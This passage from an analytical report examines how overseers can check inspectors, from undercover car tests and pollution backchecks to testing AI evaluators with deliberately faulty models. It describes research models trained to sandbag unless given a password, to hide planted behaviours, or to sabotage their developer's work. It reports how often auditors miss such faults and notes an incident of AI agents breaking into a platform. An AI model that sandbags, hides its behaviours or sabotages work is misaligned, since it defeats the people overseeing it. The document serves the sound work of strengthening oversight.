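Undercover tests can also give an inspector a reason to do the work properly. Economists call the problem of ensuring that inspectors do so "monitoring the monitor". In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that solves it under certain conditions.

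Rahman introduces the idea with a restaurant example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check the cash in the till against the night's bills and report any mismatch. If she pays him a bonus for finding mismatches, he can invent them. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count the money. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage until he has counted the cash.

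The payments need to be larger for rarer faults. Suppose a proper inspection takes $30 worth of an inspector's effort, and the overseer has planted a fault in one car out of 100 and knows the rest are sound. Under Rahman's formula, the inspector earns about $30.30 ($30 ÷ 0.99) for correctly passing a sound car, $3,000 ($30 ÷ 0.01) for correctly failing a faulty one, and nothing for a wrong answer.

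An inspector who does the work then earns $60 per car on average, or $30 after subtracting the effort. An inspector who passes or fails every car without looking earns $30 on average and spends no effort. The three strategies are equally good, so honest work becomes the best choice if the overseer pays slightly more than this.

The scheme is more awkward when real faults are common. If a waiter has robbed the till, Bob loses his wage for truthfully reporting the mismatch. He can't tell the waiter's theft from Ann's, so he still does best to report it as long as Ann is more likely to have taken the money, or the reward for catching her is high enough. But vehicle inspectors would probably object to losing their pay for failing a car that really was faulty. An overseer could avoid this by basing the reward only on cars it had prepared itself, some faulty and some sound.

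Rahman's result depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor can't tell which faults are planted, except by doing the work.
- The overseer commits to the payments in advance and keeps its word.
- The payments can be as large as necessary. In a long relationship, the value of future work can take the place of some of the money.
- The monitor cares about average pay and isn't put off by risk.
- Nobody who knows about the planted fault tells the monitor.

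The last of these is the weakest. Rahman acknowledges that collusion can defeat the contract, as it would if an agent sold garages a list of the undercover cars. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied a chain in which each guardian watches another and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt bargain. In such a chain, monitoring becomes impossible if the guardians have no ethical motives and rewards and punishments are limited.

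Vehicle programmes mostly punish inspectors for missing faults rather than reward them for finding them, and the punishment can be small compared with the gain from passing a faulty car. Georgia issued about 3 million certificates in 2019, about 3,400 per station. Suppose that 7 percent of a station's cars are faulty, as in New York, and that it receives one undercover car a year. The undercover car is then one of about 240 faulty cars, so a $500 fine amounts to an expected fine of about $2 for each car the station falsely passes. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month cost a firm in Fresno nearly $47 a month in lost profit. The comparison mixes figures from three states and nearly three decades, but it suggests that a modest fine would not deter a garage, though the threat of losing its licence might.

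### Undercover tests of other certifiers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, has used the same method on certifiers that mostly check documents. In March 2010, it reported on a test of Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. Its investigators invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It rejected two and did not respond on the other three. Real companies asked two of the fake companies about buying their products.

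The test needed no working products because Energy Star relied largely on what manufacturers told it. When a certifier relies on applicants' claims, its certification is weak and a covert test of it costs little. The government soon tightened the process, and from 2011 it required manufacturers to have products tested by accredited laboratories.

In 2009 the GAO tested the boards that review the ethics of medical research. It invented a company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation, then submitted the same proposal to three private boards. Two rejected it as too risky and one approved it. Using several boards made the test more convincing, because a certifier that fails a test alone can claim that nobody would have caught the problem. The board that approved the study closed soon afterwards.

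The GAO ran these tests to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often ethics boards approve dangerous studies, and the tests were too small for such an estimate. But one of the three boards accepted a bad proposal, which shows that an applicant can shop around for approval.

In an ordinary proficiency test, an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents only the outside body knows. The staff usually know that they are being tested and can take more care with these samples than with daily work. In a blind proficiency test, the samples are disguised as normal cases. In 1985, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a blind test of 13 laboratories that screened urine for drugs. Some laboratories missed every sample containing certain drugs. The scientists concluded that laboratories were more careful with samples they knew to be tests.

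The Houston Forensic Science Center routinely gives its analysts blind tests. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence, such as drugs, fingerprints and fired bullets, and slip it into the analysts' normal workload. Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts completed 901 of them. They spotted only 51 as tests. Disguising the tests was easier for the centre because it controlled how work reached its analysts, whereas an outside overseer has to imitate a genuine client.

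Airports have an even cheaper method, which is to superimpose images of bombs on X-ray inspectors' screens. Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration does this, and also sends people through with real weapons. The images test whether inspectors are paying attention, and can be repeated many times in a shift. Smuggling a weapon also tests the equipment and the search that should follow an alarm, but someone has to go to the airport for each test.

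### Cost, entrapment and recognition

Undercover visits are expensive because each one needs a car, an agent and a lot of paperwork. Georgia had 4,178 licensed inspectors in 2019, including some who did no tests. Visiting each of them once a year would have meant about 380 trips per agent and 230 per car. An overseer that can't afford to visit every inspector can make most of its visits to suspicious garages, but it should keep some visits random. If it visits only suspects, it can't estimate how common false passes are, and it will never send an undercover car to a garage that hides its fraud well.

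Inspectors sometimes complain of entrapment. In US criminal law, entrapment generally means that officials induced someone to commit a crime that the person was not already inclined to commit. Giving someone an opportunity is not enough. An agent who brings in a faulty car and asks for an ordinary inspection has not induced a crime, because the inspector need only do the usual work. The defence becomes more plausible if the agent begs for a pass or offers $200 for one.

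An undercover agent who asks a garage to cheat will catch more offenders than one who says nothing, because some garages cheat only when a customer asks. But the evidence may be less convincing at a hearing, because the agent helped to create the offence. Police forces that test their own officers have used both random and targeted tests. Rahman quotes a criminologist's account of wallets of marked money dropped near randomly chosen patrol officers, to see whether they would hand in the full amount. In a targeted test, money was left in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers already accused of stealing. A prior accusation gives the overseer a reason to choose that person, though it doesn't settle whether the test is fair.

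Keeping inspectors from recognizing the cars is harder. Georgia's 18 cars had to cover 691 stations, so each made at least 38 visits on average. Inspectors who change jobs or talk to each other could learn to recognize the cars. Georgia's contractor therefore keeps replacing them, buying cars of various ages and types at auctions and from private sellers. Recognition also makes the results misleading, because an inspector who spots the car will test it properly, and the overseer will record an honest inspection.

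Some stations can't be tested this way. The 25 full-year stations that Georgia did not audit covertly belonged to vehicle fleets and to new- and used-car dealers. A stranger with a car would stand out at a station that tests only its own fleet. AI evaluators are more like these stations than like walk-in garages, because they have few clients and know them well. An overseer that wanted to test an evaluator with a planted-fault model would therefore probably need a developer's help.

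## Giving AI evaluators a model with a known fault

The closest equivalent to an undercover car is an AI model deliberately trained to have a fault. An overseer would send this model to an evaluator as if it were about to be released, and see whether the evaluator reports the fault. Researchers already build such models to study how well auditors find hidden problems, but nobody appears to have used one to test an evaluator that believed the job was ordinary.

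### Making the model and confirming the fault

Planting a fault in a finished model through extra training costs far less than building a faulty model from scratch. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with planted faults from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems it can't solve.

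The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the models would act normally most of the time. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, which would have made it too easy to detect, so the researchers also trained them on answers rewritten to avoid revealing it.

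An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs to be tested with a different kind of fault, because the worry is that the model can do more than the test reveals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two models to do badly unless the input contained a password. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on capture-the-flag exercises. Its password was almost invisible, since Oak did its best when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

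An agency checks that its undercover car fails inspection before sending it out, and an overseer must likewise check that a model has the intended fault before giving it to evaluators. This is easy if a password turns the fault off, because the overseer can compare the model's scores with and without it. Taylor and colleagues required a faulty model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant.

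For other behaviours, the overseer has to put the model in situations that should trigger the fault and compare it with an unaltered model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with 50 scenarios per model, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models, comparing them with an unaltered Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the triggering prompts and clearly more often than the unaltered model, as the standard required. If an overseer had used one of the other six, an evaluator that reported no fault might have been largely correct.

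### How often auditors find the fault

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and others search for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe an influential game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its own scoring system. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the goal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that a team with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. Most evaluators today have only API access.

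Taylor and colleagues ran a harder game with Cedar, Oak and three harmless models. They had given some models odd habits, such as switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, to confuse the searchers. The searchers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

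The searchers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Training Cedar on a single worked example brought out its full ability, which showed that it was faulty. But the searchers had no time to try this on the capture-the-flag exercises, and they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. With one team and so few models, the game can't give a reliable success rate, but it shows that capable people can work hard and still pass a faulty model.

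Faults are much easier to find if the model has not learned to hide them. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who also judges Anthropic's real releases then judged all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual incriminating transcripts, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

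An AI agent can repeat a search afresh each time, unlike a person who already knows the answer. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. On average, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours.

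The choice of tools could matter even more. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs when all it could do was chat with the model. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it also had a tool that started the model's replies with many different opening words. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, so the best agents now available would probably do better.

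All these auditors knew they were in a game and wanted to find the fault, so the results measure skill. An overseer can't use them to judge how hard an evaluator works when it believes nobody is checking.

Auditors who expect a fault may also report one that isn't there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that had to name a model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the auditor questioned an ordinary Llama model, it correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8 percent of the time with one questioning method, and about half the time with two others. It often claimed wrongly that the model had a goal of maximising user engagement. An overseer should therefore send evaluators some clean models too, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting a fault in every model.

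### What a missed fault proves

Suppose an overseer sends evaluators A and B the same model with a planted fault, and only A reports the fault. B may have been lax or just unlucky. If competent, honest evaluators find this fault half the time, two equally good ones would disagree half the time.

The overseer therefore needs to know the model's detection rate, which is how often competent, honest evaluators find its fault. To see how much this matters, suppose that lax evaluators find the fault 10 percent of the time and that the overseer initially thought B had a 20 percent chance of being lax.

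| Detection rate among competent, honest evaluators | Chance that B is lax, given one miss | Misses in a row needed before an honest evaluator would be that unlucky at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22% | 13 |
| 50% | 31% | 5 |
| 95% | 82% | 1 |

When the detection rate is 22 percent, about what the AI agent achieved on the hardest AuditBench models, the overseer learns almost nothing from one miss. Repeated misses are also weaker evidence than the last column shows, because its figures are calculated as if each search were independent. An honest evaluator with a blind spot might miss the same kind of fault every time.

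The best fault for catching laxity is one that almost every competent evaluator would find, like the leaking fuel cap on an undercover car. By that standard, Oak's indentation trick would be a poor choice. The fault must also fall within the evaluator's assignment, since a firm hired to test for cyberattack skills has no duty to notice that the model flatters people.

A cruder fault could help expose fraud. For example, the model might solve about 60 percent of the 500 capture-the-flag exercises even with a bare instruction. An evaluator that reported 12 percent couldn't then blame weak elicitation. It may have invented the result or tested a different model, but it may also have used a broken tool without noticing. The overseer would still need the evaluator's records to prove fraud.

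An overseer can't safely guess how often evaluators will detect the fault. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher planted flaws in AI safety experiments and predicted how easily auditors would catch them. The predictions were only moderately accurate, even though the researcher had designed the flaws.

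Measuring how often competent evaluators find a planted fault is expensive. To be 95 percent confident that they find it at least 90 percent of the time, the overseer would need 29 evaluators to try and all of them to succeed. At $300,000 each, the low estimate for a basic AAL-1 audit, that would cost $8.7 million for one model. The field may not have 29 suitable teams, and the overseer could not later use that model to test any team that took part.

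AI agents could do the measuring for much less. Their rate of finding the fault wouldn't match that of human evaluators, since Shenoy and colleagues found that people and AI systems caught different flaws. But it could still set a minimum standard, because an evaluator has little excuse for missing a fault that an agent available to any evaluator finds almost every time.

The detection rate also applies only under the conditions in which the overseer measured it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the networks' access to the model's internals, the number of questions they could ask and their computing capacity. More questions and computing capacity helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different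 input. It would therefore be unfair to judge an evaluator that had a week of API access by the detection rate of one that had months with the model's weights.

### Getting the model to the evaluator

The GAO could test Energy Star with invented companies, but an invented AI developer probably wouldn't fool an evaluator. *The Frontier Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, would require a developer to hire a licensed evaluator (an IVO) only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An IVO might therefore have only one or two such clients, which it would assess continuously and report on at least every six months. A model with a planted fault would have to come from one of these clients.

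The model must also pass for the client's next product. An altered Llama might work in an exercise, but it wouldn't pass for a secret new model from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic avoided this problem by altering its own model. Even so, all five versions in its game, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the public version of Claude. Treutlein and colleagues say that finding the saboteurs would have been trivial if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the public one. An evaluator that has tested a client's earlier models could notice such a difference and become suspicious.

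Extra training can also leave traces inside a model, which an evaluator with access to the weights may be able to detect. Taylor and colleagues gave harmless models odd habits partly so that signs of retraining alone would not expose the faulty ones. The overseer could instead hide the traces by allowing only API access, but this also makes the fault harder to find, which changes the detection rate.

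The developer would have to lend the overseer its most valuable model, help alter it and maintain a cover story. A developer that likes having a lenient evaluator has little reason to do this, and it could spoil the test with one phone call to the evaluator. The overseer could reduce the risk of a leak by altering the model itself on the developer's premises and telling only a few people. It could also look for evaluators that find the faults more often than they should. If a fault has a detection rate of 50 percent, an evaluator without inside information would find ten such faults in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

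Developers are used to setting the terms of outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If a company keeps this much control after a serious incident, an overseer probably can't expect it to volunteer for covert tests and would need the power to require them.

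A model with a planted fault can be dangerous, especially if the fault is a real ability to carry out cyberattacks. The overseer would have to confine the model and delete it afterwards, much as states must scrap, store or restore the cars they alter. The overseer should also plant the fault in a copy of a finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay experts to try to tamper with AI systems at leading developers, but warns that attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing.

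Even a basic AI audit costs more than 10,000 times as much as an emissions inspection in New York City, and it occupies scarce specialists who could otherwise be testing a real model. An overseer that could afford two or three such tests a year would learn little about any one evaluator, for the same reason that a few undercover visits reveal little about one garage. It should probably save the tests for evaluators it already has reason to suspect.

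### Cheaper tests

Before a release, a developer often has several versions of its model, so it could send the evaluator the same version twice under different names. If the evaluator tests both honestly, the results should differ only by chance, so nobody has to plant a fault or know the correct result. If the model solves about 25 percent of 500 tasks, the two scores should be within about 5 percentage points of each other 95 percent of the time.

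Disguised duplicates could catch fraud if the evaluator made up two very different scores, and laxity if it worked hard on one copy and not the other. But an evaluator that uses the same poor prompt on both copies, whether through laxity or lack of skill, will get the same wrong answer twice. A careful fraudster would also escape detection, because it would expect two versions of one model to score alike and would invent similar scores. No one appears to have published a trial of this method on AI evaluators.

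An overseer could also test the people or AI systems that grade transcripts. It would insert a clear fault into a genuine transcript, such as the model lying about what it had just done, and mix that transcript in with the others. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of bombs onto their screens. Altering a transcript takes little work, so the overseer can use many. If a grader catches 12 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could be between 36 and 81 percent, but if it catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. The overseer must remove the altered transcripts before anyone calculates the model's score.

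Seeded transcripts can expose lax graders, who skim, and fraudulent ones, who make up their marks. But honest graders who lack skill can also miss the planted faults, and the overseer may be unable to tell the three apart. To reduce this uncertainty, the faults should be obvious. Shenoy and colleagues gave 25 people 90 minutes per case to examine full records of AI safety research, with help from AI. The participants fully identified only about one in six of the planted flaws, and nearly half of the flaws were not found by anyone. A grader who misses flaws this subtle isn't necessarily lax.

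*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends regular tests of the AI agents used in audits. Seeded transcripts would be a cheap way to run these tests. The overseer should also read the final report. In Anthropic's game, the agent would have done well on a test of individual transcripts, but its summary missed two of the three saboteurs.

The overseer may need the evaluator's own managers to insert the transcripts, just as quality staff at the Houston forensic laboratory insert mock evidence. In that case, the method can keep the graders honest, but not managers who are willing to invent a whole evaluation.

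If an evaluator mostly reviews a developer's documents, the overseer could plant an error in them. For example, the developer's safety report might list 500 completed tasks when the attached log shows only 50. An evaluator that checks the log should notice. Missing a planted error suggests laxity, or possibly lack of skill if the error takes expert knowledge to spot. It could also support a charge of fraud if the evaluator claims to have checked the log but plainly never opened it. However, this method can't detect fraud in tests that the evaluator runs itself.

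Planting an error is easy but legally awkward. The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office would penalise developers up to $1 million a day for knowingly false statements in the safety reports they must publish with new models. The error would have to stay in documents that only the evaluator sees, unless the overseer granted an exemption, as the EPA does for altered cars. The overseer should also keep a correct copy and replace the false one before anyone relies on it. There seems to be no published trial of this method on AI evaluators either.

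The easiest option is an open exam. Before licensing an evaluator, the overseer would give it several models, some faulty and some clean, and tell it that this is a test. The evaluator will do its best, so the exam can identify only a lack of skill. A good result is weak evidence of careful daily work, as it is for laboratories that know which samples are tests.

Even so, an exam would be an improvement. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that accreditation is the first thing he would build, because people who have never done this work can have online profiles that "sound amazing". The licensing requirements listed in the FRONTIER Act bill cover an applicant's written plan, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry. They do not include a practical test, though the official in charge could add one by regulation.

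The scoring could follow the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran. To win, the searchers had to be at least 90 percent confident that each faulty model was faulty, and no more than 50 percent confident that any harmless one was. They also had to give understandable evidence for each model they called faulty.

An exam needs models that the candidates haven't seen, which rules out AuditBench, since anyone can download it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has some experience of keeping test material secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see. The programme tests models rather than evaluators, and its first tasks involve analysing images, so NIST would have to build the planted-fault models from scratch. NIST would also have to examine the staff who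 do the everyday evaluations, or a firm could pass by sending its best people.

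## Repeating the test: roadside checks, backchecks and second evaluations

Undercover cars and models with planted faults show how an inspector handles a case the overseer has prepared. The overseer can also remeasure a case the inspector has already reported. This checks real work and needs no cover story. But the overseer doesn't know the right answer in advance, so when the two measurements disagree, it has to find out why.

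### Stopping cars on the street

California has tested cars at the roadside since 1985, and Hubbard used the results to measure how lenient private garages were. Alkema, Sweet and VanMil (2000), in *Roadside Inspection Program*, describe how state staff ran the tests in the late 1990s. The staff drew postcodes at random, giving more weight to areas with more cars, and closed one lane of a suitable street. A highway patrol officer waved in the next car as soon as the team finished with the last one. One team member spoke to the driver, another looked under the bonnet, and a third measured the exhaust while the car ran on portable rollers for two and a half minutes. The team calibrated its analyser every morning and checked its accuracy five times a day. Drivers could refuse, and the team then noted the licence plate for later analysis.

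Drivers can still refuse the roadside check, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Roadside Emissions Survey Program*. A bad result brings no penalty and doesn't change the car's official record. The check now takes less than five minutes and, for most cars, relies on onboard diagnostics.

Analysts then look up each car's last certificate in the state's inspection database. If a car passed at a garage within the past year but fails at the roadside, the garage may have given it a false pass.

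*Smog Check Station Performance Analysis Based On Roadside Test Results* (Klausmeier, Kishan and colleagues, 2000) matched the records in the other direction, looking at cars that failed at the roadside and only later went for their official inspection. These cars resembled undercover cars, because the state knew they were dirty and the station didn't. Test-only stations failed them about twice as often as stations that also do repairs.

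Many of the repair shops' cars still failed at the roadside after inspection, which counts against one possible innocent explanation, that a shop may fix a car before giving it the official test. Among cars from model years 1980 to 1986, the share failing at the roadside fell from about 44 percent before inspection to 38 percent after it for repair shops, compared with a drop from 48 to 31 percent for test-only stations.

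### The results in 2009 and 2026

In March 2009 the consultancy Sierra Research completed an evaluation for the state, using cars from model years 1976 to 1995 that roadside teams had tested between 2003 and 2006. Of the cars that had passed their first test at a station, 19 percent failed at the roadside within a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2010). Of those that had failed at first and then passed a retest, 49 percent failed at the roadside, according to Oglesby's *2010 Legislative Review* (2010), though the Los Angeles Times gave 59 percent. Sierra Research concluded that many of the retested cars had never been properly repaired.

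Officials called this widespread fraud, but not everyone agreed. Sherry Mehl, who then ran the Bureau of Automotive Repair, told the Los Angeles Times that some owners manipulate their own cars, for instance with additives that help a dirty engine pass. Susan Ward, who represented the testing stations, said an old car's emissions can vary above and below the limit depending on its maintenance, how long it has been driven and the weather. These explanations are plausible for a car that fails months later, but less convincing for the cars that, according to Tom Cackette of the Air Resources Board, had high emissions within days of passing a retest.

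The legislature responded by requiring regular reports on the roadside results. The Bureau of Automotive Repair published the latest in July 2026, based on about 35,000 roadside tests over two years.

| Cars tested at the roadside | Failed, having passed their first station test | Failed, having failed at a station and then passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006, model years 1976–1995 | 19% | 49% |
| 2022–2023, model years 2000 and later | 13% of 6,167 cars | 30% of 345 cars |
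| 2024–2025, model years 2000 and later | 14% of 25,148 cars | 65% of 125 cars |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the older cars took a tailpipe test and most newer ones had their onboard diagnostics checked instead. The jump from 30 to 65 percent is also hard to interpret. The bureau attributes it to the small number of cars, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a large change, even in samples of this size. The mix of cars has probably changed too, because the bureau recruited many more new cars in 2024 and 2025.

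Comparing stations with each other avoids some of these problems, because cars wear out regardless of which station passed them. Cars last certified by stations that later lost their licences, or had them suspended, failed roadside checks about 14 percentage points more often than cars from stations in good standing. In the previous report, the gap was only 2 points. The bureau notes that the group of punished stations changes from one report to the next.

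Roadside tests reveal little about any one station. California has more than 8,000 stations, so 35,000 tests over two years amount to about four cars per station. Like undercover visits, roadside tests are much better at measuring the whole industry.

### Why an honestly passed car may fail later

About 7 percent of newer cars fail their official inspection, but the roadside tests suggest the true figure is closer to 15 percent. If both numbers were right and the two groups of cars were alike, stations would have wrongly passed about 1.5 million cars in two years. The Bureau of Automotive Repair gives several reasons to doubt this estimate.

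Most importantly, owners repair their cars before the inspection. Many garages offer a cheap or free check beforehand, and the state mails owners a reminder about 90 days before the deadline. Over those three months, the failure rate drops from 10 to 5 percent. The bureau estimates that such repairs kept 580,000 cars, or 3 percent of those inspected, from failing.

Some of the cars tested at the roadside have only just moved to California or become old enough for inspection, so no station has passed them yet. The roadside cars also differ from the rest in age, mileage and region. The bureau attributes another 2 points of the gap to these differences and to cars whose onboard diagnostics had not finished their self-checks. It concludes that fraud is limited to about 5 percent of inspections.

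That figure is uncertain. It is based on a 10-point gap between the two failure rates, but 7 and 15 percent are only 8 points apart, which would leave 3 percent. The bureau also hasn't yet subtracted the cars that broke down after an honest inspection, though it plans to analyse the effect of time in its 2028 report. The remainder includes incompetent inspections too.

The roadside tests could also miss false passes for other reasons. Roadside teams skip some of the visual checks that stations must do. Nearly 40 percent of the drivers they stopped refused the test, and those drivers' cars were almost three years older on average than the cars tested. The bureau is reassured that the two groups of cars had similar inspection histories. But a false pass looks like any other pass in an inspection history, so the comparison can't rule out that drivers whose cars had falsely passed were more likely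 to refuse.

Even 3 to 5 percent would be a lot. If stations correctly fail 7 percent of cars and wrongly pass another 3 to 5 percent, they pass 30 to 42 percent of the cars that should fail. This estimate is very rough for the reasons above, but it is in line with the estimates of 20 to 50 percent that Bennett and colleagues cite.

### Backchecks in Gujarat

Most of these difficulties shrink if the overseer repeats the measurement soon afterwards, in the same place and by the same method. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such backchecks as part of a larger reform in the Indian state of Gujarat.

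Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send a report to the regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the economists estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

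The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The economists chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within about two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
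4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced backchecks at some of these plants, which showed how the ordinary system worked.

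The audits worked badly. The legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met it, and 73 percent of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, only 19 percent of readings were in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

The auditors' readings were bunched just under the limit, but the engineers' backcheck readings were not, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to hide a very good result, so some auditors probably didn't measure at all and wrote down a number that would attract no attention.

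Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the reform didn't eliminate false reporting. For particulates, 39 percent of the readings at reformed plants were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the backchecks there.

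About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to cut pollution once reports were honest.

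The economists tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody can say how much the backchecks achieved on their own. Two findings give hints about the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants if engineers had recently backchecked another of their clients. But Duflo and colleagues argue that backchecks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. They also warn that the results might fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

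### Rerunning an AI evaluation

AI models are in one way easier to backcheck than factories or cars. A factory's emissions vary from day to day and a car can break down between tests, but a stored copy of an AI model doesn't change. If the developer keeps the exact version that the evaluator tested, along with its instructions, safety filters and tools, an overseer could repeat the test a year later under nearly the same conditions.

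The overseer would pick some of the tasks at random after receiving the evaluator's report, so that the evaluator couldn't take care with those tasks alone. The evaluator would hand over its prompts, software, settings and grading rules, and the overseer's staff or a second evaluator would run the chosen tasks again. The overseer would also need access to the stored model, which a developer might refuse unless the law required it. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow the official in charge to order repeat assessments.

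Repeating some tasks from every report is probably better than repeating all the tasks from a few. An evaluator with one client might write only two reports a year. If the overseer checked one report in five, the evaluator would have a 64 percent chance of getting through the year unchecked.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 10 of 200 hacking tasks, or 5 percent. The overseer reruns 100 of the tasks, and the model solves 12. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a statistician can calculate

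z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks, and p is the success rate for both runs together. Here p is 22 out of 300, or 7.3 percent. The difference of 7 percentage points is divided by about 3.2 points, which gives a z of about 2.2. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

This is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of anything. The formula is only approximate when there are so few successes. An exact calculation shows that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3.5 percent of the time. An overseer that checked 100 honest reports this way would expect three or four such gaps.

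The overseer can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing totals. Suppose the evaluator reported 5 successes on the 100 tasks that the overseer reran, and the model solved 12 in the rerun. If those 12 included the original 5, all seven disagreements would go in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 1.6 percent of the time. If they included only 2 of the original 5, the disagreements would split ten to three, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore have to report the result of every task as well as the total.

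A small rerun can easily miss a real problem. If the model's true success rate is 12 percent and the evaluator's method yields only 5 percent, a rerun of 100 tasks would give a significant result about 58 percent of the time. Rerunning all 200 tasks would raise this to about 71 percent, and running each task several times would raise it further.

A gap that is too large for chance could still have explanations other than fraud:

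- **Elicitation.** The overseer may have used a better prompt, allowed more attempts or given the model more computing power.
- **A different model.** The developer may have supplied the wrong version, or a safety filter may have been switched on in only one of the tests.
- **Faulty equipment.** A server that crashed during the first test would have made some tasks impossible.
- **Grading.** Two people, or two AI graders, may disagree about what counts as a success.

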